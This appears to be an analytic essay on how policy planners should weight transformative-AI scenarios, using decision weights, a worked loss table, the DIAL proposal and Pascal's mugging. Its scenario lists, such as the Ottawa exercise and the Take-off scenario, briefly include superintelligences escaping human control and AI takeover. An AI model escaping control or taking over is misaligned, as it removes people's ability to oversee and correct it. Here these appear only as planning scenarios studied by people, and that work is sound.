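# Weighting AI scenarios in policy planning: by the action they require or by their probability

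## What the proposal says and why planners disagree about it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A minister who asks officials when to expect it may hear that it could come in two years or in thirty, with well-informed people supporting each estimate. The minister still has to set a budget, draft laws and hire staff this year, and some measures are worthwhile only if the early date is right. One natural approach is to give each possible future attention in proportion to its probability. Some writers on AI policy think governments should give transformative futures more weight than that, because only those futures call for early and specific measures.

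Set out as an argument, the proposal has three premises:

1. Transformative AI requires governments to act before anyone can confirm that it is on its way.
2. The necessary measures are specific to it, so a government would not take them for other reasons.
3. Ordinary policy can deal with the other scenarios when they arrive.

The proposal is that planners should give transformative-AI scenarios more weight than their probability alone would justify. The reason is that a government that has made no special preparations can legislate later at little loss if AI develops slowly, but won't get a second chance if AI develops fast. Today's decisions therefore matter most in the fast case.

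The argument needs all three premises to hold. A government that could count on enough warning could wait. Expert staff, reporting channels and legal powers help in many scenarios, and if they would also suffice for transformative AI, a government could build them without deciding how much weight to give that scenario. And if other scenarios also need early measures, they deserve extra weight for the same reason, and raising every scenario's weight by the same factor leaves their proportions unchanged.

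The premise about timing compares lead time with warning time. Lead time is the time between deciding on a measure and having it work. Warning time runs from when decision-makers accept that a scenario is under way to when they need the measure. If lead time is longer, the government has to start before the scenario is confirmed. A licensing system that takes three years to legislate and staff would be too late for a development with one year's warning. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), expects very little warning. He thinks the uncertainty will probably last until events are upon us, when only knee-jerk responses will remain.

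Measures with long lead times can still be worthwhile. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a project that takes five years to pay off keeps roughly 80% of its expected value. His median date is 2038, so a twelve-year project begun in 2026 has about even odds of finishing in time.

### Who argues for something like it

Ord comes closest to the proposal, advising governments, civil society and academics to hedge against early arrival by focusing "somewhat more on short timelines than the raw probabilities would warrant". Ord also warns policymakers against waiting for certainty and against treating broad uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date is convenient, like a mayor who hears that the nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it will not.

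Both warnings are sound, but neither justifies giving a scenario more weight than its probability. The mayor's mistake is to give a 20% risk no weight, which weighting by probability would correct. Ord would give early arrival extra weight for a separate reason, which is that the world would be least prepared for it. Ord does not put a figure on "somewhat", and exempts people who already work professionally on the AI transition, who in Ord's view hedge strongly towards early dates and may even be betting on them.

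A Canadian exercise produced more urgent advice. In March 2025 the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, brought about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives together for a day in Ottawa. Cass-Beggs and da Mota, in *AI National Security Scenarios* (2026), report the results. The participants considered five scenarios for 2030:

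- AI progress stalls at about today's level.
- AI becomes advanced and mostly controllable, but falls short of general human ability, and society grows vulnerable to it.
- Two or more actors control rival superintelligences, systems far beyond human ability.
- One actor controls the only superintelligence.
- One or more superintelligences escape human control.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend that governments act immediately on the most challenging scenarios, including those in which human-level or superhuman systems appear within five years. They accept that one can reasonably doubt that timetable, but consider it imprudent to remain unprepared. They cite the growing plausibility of these scenarios, the possibly short time left and the scale of the harm. These are good reasons for preparing, but they do not make up the full three-premise argument, and one passage counts against its third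 premise. They write that even if AI stayed at its 2026 level, the spread of existing systems would probably bring an unprecedented transformation of the world. It is not obvious that ordinary policy could handle that transformation as it happened.

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025), Matan Chorev and Joel Predd of the research organisation RAND draw instead on history, citing the September 11 attacks, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In each case, they argue, American leaders could see the underlying trends but failed to plan for the most challenging form those trends might take. The examples show that failing to prepare can be harmful, but all three are shocks that did happen. A fair test would also count the shocks that governments prepared for and never met, along with the cost of preparing.

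Others prefer policies that do not depend on which scenario occurs. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on American strategy published on Kritik Bakis, describes eight possible AI futures and warns against planning for only one. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) similarly argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it assumes the decisive events will come in 2027 and has no fallback if they come later.

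### Three meanings of "weight"

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "weight", which can mean a degree of belief, an influence on a choice, or a share of money and attention. These can differ widely. For example, a town council might have a low degree of belief in a severe flood, putting its chance at 1% a year. But if the council is choosing between two hospital sites that are equal except that one is on the flood plain, the flood risk fully determines the choice. If the dry site costs no more, the council also spends none of its budget on avoiding the flood.

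Decision weight measures a scenario's influence on a choice. It is the scenario's probability times how much better one option turns out than the other in that scenario. Even a very likely scenario has a decision weight of zero if both options turn out equally well in it.

Ord's advice is about how to divide effort, as is that of Cass-Beggs and da Mota, who want officials to spend time on scenarios that may look extreme. None of them asks anyone to believe that advanced AI is likelier to arrive early than the evidence suggests, though critics often reply as if they did. Ord describes cautious commentators who answer talk of early arrival by saying that ten or twenty years is more likely than a few. He points out that both sides can be right, because the early date can be less probable and still deserve a great deal of preparation. It is harder to settle whether a planner who has worked out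 the decision weights correctly has any reason to give early scenarios extra weight. If not, the proposal is a reminder to do the ordinary calculation properly.

### Forecasts as of December 2026

Estimates moved sharply in November, largely because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is an independent group that evaluates AI models, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave it access to internal data. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, summarises the finding that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In August, the forecasting group's most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large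 AI-driven speed-up by November at under 4%.

Several other forecasts come from Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interviews. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), Patel interviews the head of the Alignment Research Center, who also sits on OpenAI's board. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel hosts Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. Patel defends a personal forecast in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Google DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg have also given dates. Kanchwala (2026) reports Hassabis's forecast in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Legg's definition of "minimal AGI" comes from The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, and his newer figure of 65% comes from Digg's *Shane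 Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

| Forecaster | What would arrive | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows development | 1 in 3 within a year | Patel |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Lifland and colleagues |
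| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI": an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 65% before 2028 | The Decoder; Digg |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI (artificial general intelligence): human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Within two to three years | Kanchwala |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Superintelligence | By 2030 | Patel |
| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world if its aims went wrong, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% range from 3 to 100 years | Ord |
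| Ege Erdil | "Full automation" | Median 2040 | Patel |

Much of the spread comes from the middle column. Legg doesn't expect full AGI, which covers exceptional feats such as new scientific theories, until three to six years after minimal AGI, so the 65% doesn't estimate the chance of a change on the scale of the industrial revolution. Erdil's phrase is also loose. It may not mark the same point as the full automation of remote work, which an earlier Erdil forecast, quoted by Ord, put at 2045. Ord's own forecast is older than METR's assessment. Mowshowitz adds that people confuse three dates: when a company builds a system, when the system affects the physical world, and when human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The last date matters most to a planner, since any measure has to be working by then.

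Forecasters' recent record suggests that they tend to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of events. Superforecasters, people with proven records in geopolitical prediction, underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. However, most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on output and employment, so the record is a better guide to capabilities than to social change. The record is also a reason to revise probabilities. A planner who raises the probability of early dates because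 forecasters tend to be late, and then gives those dates extra weight for the same reason, has counted the same evidence twice.

### Deep uncertainty, scenarios and forecasts

Decision analysts call uncertainty "deep" when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the situation, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. For transformative AI, all three are unknown or disputed.

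The dispute about the model concerns what happens once AI can do AI research. Kokotajlo expects a feedback loop in which better systems find better methods, which produce better systems, even with a fixed stock of computing power. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin for much confidence in a loop that strong. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings as strong evidence on how soon AI will fully automate the research and moderate evidence on whether progress will then keep accelerating. More data may not settle the dispute quickly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR and Anthropic researchers who saw all of it still found several plausible readings.

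Probability estimates are also unstable. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 within three months. On values, Cass-Beggs and da Mota treat the size of a risk as a technical estimate and the level of risk a society will accept as a political decision that forecasts cannot settle.

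People who disagree about a probability can still agree on a decision. Kokotajlo puts the chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 at over 50%, while Erdil puts it at around 20%. Both told Patel that the gap is not huge and that the world needs a workable plan either way. If a measure is worth taking at a 15% chance, they can both support it without settling their disagreement.

A scenario describes one way the future could go and is used to test plans. A forecast assigns a probability to an outcome. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, explains the trade-off between them in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026): vague statements are more likely to be true, but a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to work through, even when the story is unlikely. A story with five independent details, each 70% likely, has about a 17% chance of coming true in full.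 A planner should therefore give weight to all the futures in which the same measure would help. For example, the case for securing AI laboratories against theft would hold even if most of the details in *AI 2027* turned out to be wrong.

Confusing a scenario's weight in planning with its probability leads to mistakes. Ord notes that many media outlets reported *AI 2027* as a precise prediction, and expects some people to dismiss its authors if 2027 passes uneventfully. Planning only for the most likely date is also risky. Kokotajlo's forecast from before the November revisions gave a 28% chance that AI would match top experts during the current American presidential term, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would have covered about a third of the probability. Scenario exercises can also mislead. Three of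 the five Ottawa scenarios involve superintelligence because the organisers chose cases that would reveal neglected risks, and an official would be wrong to infer from that share that superintelligence is 60% likely.

Planners in other fields have three methods for this kind of decision. In robust decision making, they test each option against many possible futures to find the conditions under which it fails. In minimax regret, they choose the option whose largest regret across scenarios is smallest, where regret is the extra loss in a scenario from not making the best choice for it. In real options analysis, they put a value on being able, but not obliged, to take a step later, once they have learned more.

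## Working out how much weight a scenario already has

An ordinary comparison of options already takes account of how badly a scenario needs action. A planner estimates the loss from each option in each scenario, multiplies it by the scenario's probability and adds up the results. The best option is the one with the smallest total, its expected loss. To compare two options, a and b, the planner can work directly with the differences between them. Option a is better than option b when this sum over all scenarios s is positive:

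Σ p(s) × [loss(b, s) − loss(a, s)]

Here p(s) is the probability of scenario s, and loss(b, s) is the loss if the government picks b and s happens. Each term in the sum is the decision weight of one scenario. A positive term favours a and a negative term favours b.

A scenario in which both options do equally well drops out of the sum. If officials see a 60% chance of a financial crisis that halts AI investment, but every AI policy under discussion would do equally well in it, they can ignore the crisis when choosing between those policies.

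*The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK Treasury's rules for appraising public spending, allows officials to use an expected value as their central estimate of a cost or benefit, but the default is the most likely value. That default would be a serious mistake for transformative AI, because if its probability is 10%, officials who plan only for the most likely outcome will give it no weight. Some of the appeal of giving it extra weight may come from seeing planners make this mistake, but using expected values is enough to correct it.

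### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A government can wait, build capacity (expert staff, reporting channels and legal powers), or take early specific action, such as setting up a licensing system for the largest AI developers. Either transformative AI arrives (T) or progress stays ordinary (O). Society suffers a loss of 100 if it is unprepared when transformative AI arrives.

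| Option | Loss in T | Loss in O |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 |
| Build capacity | 50 | 3 |
| Early specific action | 30 | 25 |

If p is the probability of T, the expected losses are:

- Wait: 100p
- Build capacity: 50p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 47p
- Early specific action: 30p + 25(1 − p) = 25 + 5p

Building capacity beats waiting when 3 + 47p is less than 100p, which is true when p is above 3/53, or 5.7%. Specific action beats building capacity when 25 + 5p is less than 3 + 47p, which is true when p is above 22/42, or 52.4%. So the government should wait if the probability is below 5.7%, build capacity if it is between 5.7% and 52.4%, and take specific action if it is above 52.4%.

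At a probability of 10%, T contributes 0.1 × (100 − 50) = +5.0 to the case for building capacity over waiting. O contributes 0.9 × (0 − 3) = −2.7. The total is +2.3, so the government should build capacity. Despite its low probability, T supplies about 65% of the combined size of the two terms. In this sense, an unlikely scenario can properly have much more influence than its probability suggests, without anyone adjusting the numbers.

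The same scenario has much less influence when the government compares specific action with building capacity. With the probability of T still at 10%, T contributes only 0.1 × (50 − 30) = +2.0, against −19.8 from O. It therefore makes little sense to ask how much weight transformative AI deserves without saying which options are being compared.

The table already reflects the proposal's three premises. Waiting loses 100 in T because action is needed before confirmation, and a longer warning time would reduce that loss. Early action loses 25 in O because the measures are specific and mostly wasted there. Waiting loses 0 in O on the premise that ordinary policy can deal with other scenarios. Someone who accepts these premises has good grounds for choosing these numbers, but the premises give no further reason to favour T once the table includes them.

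Officials can also use the thresholds when they are unsure of the probability. The Treasury calls such a threshold a "switching value", the point at which an option stops being worth its cost, and officials must calculate switching values for their preferred option. *Green Book supplementary guidance examples of appraisal calculations* describes a project with benefits of £3.54 million, an initial investment of £2 million and other costs of £958,000. The project remains worthwhile until the initial investment reaches £2.582 million. The same calculation gives a probability threshold when the probability is the unknown. A minister in the worked example only needs to believe that the chance of T is between 5.7% and 52.4%, not that it is exactly 10%.

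### Counting the need for action twice

Suppose the true probability of T is 30%. The expected loss is 17.1 from building capacity and 26.5 from specific action, so the government should build capacity. An adviser argues that T should count three times as much because only T needs early action. Tripling T's weight gives it 90 parts to O's 70, which raises its share to 56%. Specific action then looks slightly better, and the government chooses it. The true probability is still 30%, so this choice adds 9.4 to the expected loss. The adviser has counted the need for action twice, because the table already included it as the gap between losing 100 and losing 50 or 30.

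Tripling changes the decision only at some probabilities. If T's true probability is 10%, tripling raises its share to 25%, and building capacity is still best. If the true probability is between 26.8% and 52.4%, tripling leads the government to take specific action too early. If it is between 2.0% and 5.7%, tripling leads the government to build capacity when waiting would be better.

*The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) describes a similar mistake by American regulators assessing cancer risks. The Environmental Protection Agency looked for a plausible upper bound on a chemical's risk rather than the most accurate estimate, and made a cautious assumption at each step of the calculation. These assumptions multiply, so if a risk is the product of five independent factors and an assessor doubles each one, the estimate is 32 times too high.

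Nichols and Zeckhauser object that cautious assumptions can put risks in the wrong order, because the most uncertain risks leave the most room for exaggeration. In one example, substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator who controls B more strictly increases the total risk. A government could similarly misdirect its effort if it inflates the probability of transformative AI but leaves its estimates for pandemics or blackouts alone.

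Nichols and Zeckhauser accept caution, but want policymakers to express it in the value they place on outcomes and keep the probabilities accurate. They compare this to buying insurance. A homeowner may sensibly pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1 in 1,000 chance of fire, although the expected loss is only $100. The homeowner strongly wants to avoid losing the house, but doesn't need to overestimate the chance of fire. A minister who thinks 100 understates the harm of meeting transformative AI unprepared should likewise raise that figure, which colleagues can see and challenge.

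### The DIAL proposal

In *Timelines to what?* (June 2026), tlevin, who works on AI and American public policy at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, proposes a more careful version of extra weighting. People would plan around a distribution called DIAL, short for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage". Decision importance is the share of the most important decisions about AI that will fall in each period, and leverage is how much a person's work can affect those decisions.

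The starting figures come from a conversation with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. The calculation multiplies each period's importance by a leverage factor and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. The last column shows the results with the factors 3 and 1/3 replaced by 2 and 1/2.

| Period | Decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Product | DIAL share | Share with softer multipliers |
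|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% | 32% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% | 26% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% | 21% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% | 21% |

The 44% is closer to a share of decision weight, like the 65% in the worked example, than to the probability that transformative AI arrives before 2029. Even the original 15% is not a probability of arrival. Greenblatt puts the chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 at about 25%, but expects many of the important decisions to come after that milestone. The multiplier then adds a judgement about where work will achieve most. A planner who entered the 44% in the loss table as a probability would count leverage twice.

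The early period's share rises from 15% to 44% entirely because of the multipliers, which are guesses. They come from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and tlevin writes that they are quite possibly "totally wrong".

But some decisions need only a rough multiplier. The main example in *Timelines to what?* is a person deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036. Using decision importance alone, the student gives up 15 points of influence and gains 40% of the later period's 45 points, or 18, so the degree is worthwhile. With a multiplier of 3 on the early period, the student gives up 45 points to gain the same 18, so it isn't. The answer changes at a multiplier of 1.2, so the student doesn't need to know whether the right figure is 2 or 3.

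Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. People who favour working on the early case usually point out that fewer others will have worked on the problem by then and that the risk of AI taking over is greater. MacAskill and Taylor reply that it also matters how good the future would be if humanity avoided a takeover. Taylor estimates that it would be 29% better in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, and MacAskill 54% better, mainly because a sudden transition makes extreme concentration of power more likely. On those figures, work on the 2027 case is the better choice only if it reduces takeover risk by at least that much more than work on the 2035 case would.

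MacAskill and Taylor think well-informed people who can start work immediately probably meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend large sums well at short notice. People trying to improve the future in other ways should perhaps focus on 2045. MacAskill and Taylor are unsure of all this, and say that estimates made on another day could easily have reversed the ranking of the early and middle cases. But if they are right that leverage depends on the kind of work, a government should not use a multiplier meant for someone planning a career. A ministry that needs three years to pass a law is probably more like a funder than like people who can start immediately.

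### What could still justify extra weight

The best-developed reason for giving early scenarios extra attention is that others neglect them. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) compares AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. If no one knows how hard a problem is, each additional unit of work probably helps less than the one before. Less work will have been done if AI comes early, so an extra unit helps more in that case.

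Cotton-Barratt's first model multiplies three ratios, using median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Early AI was 0.22 times as likely as later AI. Work on early AI was 1.5 times as well targeted, because the near future is easier to foresee. Later AI would receive 10 times as much work in total. Their product is 3.3, so an extra unit of work on early AI was about three times as valuable as one on later AI, despite the lower probability.

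The individual estimates varied so much that combining the lowest figure for each ratio gives 0.12, while combining the highest gives 153. A second model, in which work on a problem attracts more work later, gave a ratio of about 1.5 to 1 in favour of the later problem. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither problem was overwhelmingly more important and that early AI might be getting too little attention.

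Neglect is a good reason to move effort because effort makes more difference on a neglected problem. This effect belongs in the loss figures, which should already reflect what companies and other governments will do. The reasoning applies less neatly to a government than to an individual researcher, who can treat the world's neglect as fixed. A large government that takes up a neglected problem makes it noticeably less neglected, so the benefit of each further step should fall as the government does more.

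The figures can also change if governments revise their plans as they learn more, which the table does not allow for. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, argues that it is easier to switch from preparing for early AI to preparing for late AI than the reverse, because a late arrival leaves time to change course. Suppose the government in the example could reassign its licensing staff if progress stayed ordinary, cutting the loss from 25 to 15. The threshold for specific action would fall from 52.4% to 37.5%. But some work takes decades and cannot be rushed at the end, which is a reason to start it now. Delaney suggests planning for AI to arrive earlier than the median date, around the 30th percentile, but accepts that in theory people should consider their impact at every possible date, weighted by how likely that date is.

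The choice is harder when nobody can defend a single probability. If credible estimates run from 10% to 50%, building capacity is best throughout, so the disagreement doesn't affect the choice. But if they run from 3% to 60%, each of the three options is best somewhere in the range. A planner willing to average the estimates can still use the formula. If they find 3% and 60% equally plausible, they should act as if the probability were 31.5% and build capacity. A planner who thinks any such average is arbitrary needs another rule, such as comparing regrets.

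The more alarming scenario should not always get the benefit of the doubt. *Responsible precautions for uncertain environmental risks* reports that people overreact to novel threats when both the probability and the outcome are unclear, and warns that policies based on this reaction can divert resources from larger, known risks. Transformative AI is novel and unclear in both respects. People can also underreact, as many forecasters of AI capabilities recently did, but the remedy is to revise the probability.

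### When huge stakes meet tiny probabilities

The formula already accounts for how bad an unlikely disaster would be, and it may give such disasters too much weight. In the worked example, building capacity reduces the loss in T by 50 and increases the loss in O by 3, which puts the threshold at 5.7%. If someone argued that the true reduction is 50 billion because transformative AI could end civilisation, the threshold would fall to about 1 in 17 billion. A planner could justify almost any measure by describing a bad enough disaster that it might prevent.

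Philosophers discuss an extreme version called Pascal's Mugging, which *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. A stranger threatens someone with an astronomical punishment unless they hand over a small sum. The victim is almost certain that the threat is empty, but the punishment is so large that even a tiny chance of it makes the expected loss from refusing greater than the sum demanded.

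It is surprisingly hard to avoid this conclusion without accepting something else that seems wrong. Imagine a certain benefit, and an offer to make it ten times larger in exchange for reducing its probability by one hundredth. The trade looks attractive. So does the same trade again, and again after that. After 2,000 trades the benefit is unimaginably large, but its probability is below 1 in 500 million. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory of how to value risky prospects faces a choice of this kind:

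- A reckless theory accepts the final gamble, giving up a certain benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous one.
- A timid theory refuses one of the trades, and so may pass up any gain, however large, to avoid a slight increase in risk.
- A non-transitive theory approves each trade but rejects the overall result, and so denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

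Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, accepts the reckless answer because the alternatives seem worse. For example, someone who refuses such gambles may have to let remote events that their choice cannot affect, even events in ancient Egypt, change how they rank their options. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, replies that the reckless answer would have people constantly pursuing tiny chances of infinite value. No one can be certain that infinite value is impossible, and any chance of it would outweigh every finite benefit.

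Another response is to treat probabilities below some cutoff as zero. But a likely event can consist entirely of unlikely ones. If a 10% chance of transformative AI within ten years is divided among particular days, laboratories and technical methods, each combination has a tiny probability, and a planner who ignored every combination would ignore the whole 10%. A supporter of cutoffs needs a way to tell such cases from real long shots, and Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that some ways of doing so bring the reckless verdicts back. A planner could instead cap how bad any outcome can count as being, which keeps the threshold from falling to zero but requires a justification for the cap.

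Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, keep ordinary decision theory and look for possibilities that the mugger left out. The victim might gain an equally vast reward by refusing, from a source nobody has mentioned. If there are many such possibilities, the victim can discount the mugger's offer. A planner can similarly ask whether a measure might cause a disaster as well as prevent one. A licensing system might stop a dangerous AI project, but it might also concentrate power in the few companies that hold licences. But Barrett doubts that such possibilities cancel exactly in every case, and with stakes this large even a small imbalance would determine the decision.

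Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes a weaker rule, which is to reject any option that another stochastically dominates. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching or exceeding every level of outcome, and a higher chance for some level. People who care about the total value in the world are already very uncertain about that total, whatever they choose. Tarsney shows that with enough of this background uncertainty, many options with a higher expected value also become dominant, so the rule requires them. It doesn't require gambles whose appeal depends on sufficiently small probabilities of extreme payoffs, such as paying the mugger. This is attractive for a planner because it still keeps most ordinary expected-value advice.

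The probability of transformative AI is not tiny in any of the main forecasts. Even Erdil, a sceptic, gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029. In the worked example, building capacity is the recommended choice at that probability with a loss of only 100, so a government can justify it without invoking the end of civilisation.

Even when a scenario is fairly likely, a particular measure may have only a tiny chance of making a difference. If transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving and a proposed law has a one in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe when it does, the law's benefit depends on a probability of 1 in 10 million. The case for the law then has the same structure as the mugger's threat. Officials who propose such a law should state separately how likely the scenario is and how likely the law is to help, because readers can easily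 overlook a negligible chance that the law helps when the scenario itself is fairly likely.

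## Checking whether only transformative AI needs early action

The case for giving transformative AI extra weight assumes that it alone calls for early, specific measures. That assumption is false if even one ordinary scenario needs its own measure to begin before anyone can confirm that the scenario is coming. Governments are already acting on one such scenario outside AI, the possibility that quantum computers will break today's encryption. Their planning also provides a simple test of whether a measure can wait.

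### Testing whether a measure can wait

No known quantum computer can break the encryption that protects most internet traffic, and experts disagree about when one will. But a spy can record encrypted messages today and read them once such a machine exists. The mathematician Michele Mosca reduced the problem to three numbers:

- X is how many years the secrets must stay secret.
- Y is how many years it will take to replace the encryption.
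- Z is how many years remain until a quantum computer can break it.

If X + Y is greater than Z, some secrets will get out too early even if the replacement starts today, because the last message under the old encryption goes out in year Y and must stay secret until year X + Y.

Official deadlines suggest a value for Y. In March 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to locate their vulnerable encryption by 2028, replace it in their highest-priority systems by 2031 and finish by 2035. Under a European Union roadmap from June 2025, member states should start by the end of 2026 and protect high-risk uses by the end of 2030. Counting from December 2026, the UK schedule makes Y about nine years. For medical records that must stay private for ten years, X + Y is 19, so the schedule is safe only if no such machine exists before about 2045. A machine that arrived at the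 end of 2038 would expose ten-year secrets sent between the end of 2028 and the end of 2035, and each year of delay in replacing the encryption would expose another year of messages.

The same sum works for AI measures. Y is the lead time, and X is how long before the scenario any harm starts building up. Suppose an AI company needs three years to secure its laboratories, and secrets stolen today would still help a rival two years later. The company then has to start five years before the scenario arrives. For many measures X is zero, so the test only compares the lead time with the time left.

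The test shows only that waiting has a downside. Whether a measure is worth taking still depends on its decision weights. A short Z can also mean that it is already too late for slow measures, and some people in AI safety have given up on policy for this reason. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, call giving up premature and report Californian proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. A government that fears an early date can favour measures like these, which work quickly once the law is in place.

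### Scoring measures against scenarios

To check whether only transformative AI needs early action, a planner can list several scenarios, including ordinary ones, and the measures under discussion. For each pairing of a scenario and a measure, the planner asks how long the measure would take to work, whether it would help only in that scenario, whether the government could undo it, and how much harm it would do if the scenario never came.

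Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced AI*, provide a ready-made set of five scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. Each has two endings:

- **Plateau:** AI progress levels off. Either AI shares crash while useful products spread, or hackers strip the safeguards from an open model, one that anyone can download, and launch a wave of automated attacks.
- **Big AI:** Three American companies control about 85% of the market for advanced AI. Either AI agents do 40% of America's cognitive work by 2029, or the companies block regulation by threatening to withdraw their services.
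- **Diplomacy:** A serious incident pushes governments to cooperate, leading to an international licensing system or a pause that starts to break down.
- **Arms Race:** The United States and China run secret state-backed projects, leading to war or an uneasy balance between three blocs.
- **Take-off:** AI automates its own development, leading to abundance or to humans losing control.

Take-off clearly involves transformative AI, and Plateau clearly does not. The others fall somewhere between, at least in their early years.

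The way the researchers chose these scenarios affects the scores. According to the Centre for Future Generations, they started with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research threefold. These allow 512 combinations, and the researchers discarded those they found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They also left out futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse, because they considered misuse more relevant to policy, not because they thought such futures unlikely. Open models will therefore look worse than they should in any table built on this set. Plateau also needs a later start date, because it has progress levelling off in late 2026, when METR found that Anthropic's progress was speeding up.

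Most of the measures in the table are current proposals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the limit among five principles for legislation, alongside audits and evaluators who work inside companies with the same access as employees. According to *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the limit internally. The AI Futures Project wants a pause and a deal with China.

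The scores are rough judgements, and a ministry should replace them with its own. A plus means the measure helps, two pluses mean it helps a lot, a minus means it does harm, and ± means the result depends on how the scenario unfolds.

| Measure | Plateau | Big AI | Diplomacy | Arms Race | Take-off | Lead time | Can the government undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security repairs for hospitals, schools and power grids | ++ | + | + | ++ | + | Years | Yes |
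| Incident reporting and expert staff | + | + | + | + | + | 1–2 years | Yes |
| Income support and retraining | 0 | ++ | + | + | + | Years | Partly |
| Limits on banks' exposure to AI investments | ++ | − | 0 | 0 | − | 1–2 years | Yes |
| Support for powerful open models | ± | + | − | − | − | Months | No, once people have downloaded them |
| Speed limit on self-improving AI | 0 | 0 | + | ± | ++ | 1–3 years | Yes |
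| Pause agreed with China | − | − | + | ± | ++ | Years | Partly |

Each row shows both a measure's specificity and its harm. Security repairs and incident reporting help in every scenario, so a government can justify them without deciding how likely Take-off is. The speed limit and the pause fit the proposal's description of early specific action, but limits on banks' exposure are just as specific, and they serve Plateau. In a comment on Delaney's essay, a reader suggests a similar grid with arrival dates as columns, and adds that a measure that scores well in every column is an unusually good choice for someone who is very uncertain.

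### Ordinary scenarios that also need an early start

A crash in AI investment is probably the clearest example of an AI scenario, other than transformative AI, that needs early action. Markets can fall in days, while rules that stop banks from lending too much against AI companies take a year or more to write and only help if they are in force before the crash. The earlier comparison could ignore a financial crisis because every AI policy in it did equally well in that scenario. Once the options include financial rules, the crisis has a decision weight like any other scenario.

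Slow change in the labour market gives more warning, so the need for early action is less obvious, but education takes even longer to respond. Suppose a university needs two years to redesign a law degree and three to teach it. If AI takes over most junior legal work in 2031, the university has to start in 2026, when employment figures may have barely changed. Income support is easier to delay, since a government with a working benefits system can raise payments quickly. So the labour scenario needs some early measures, mainly in education.

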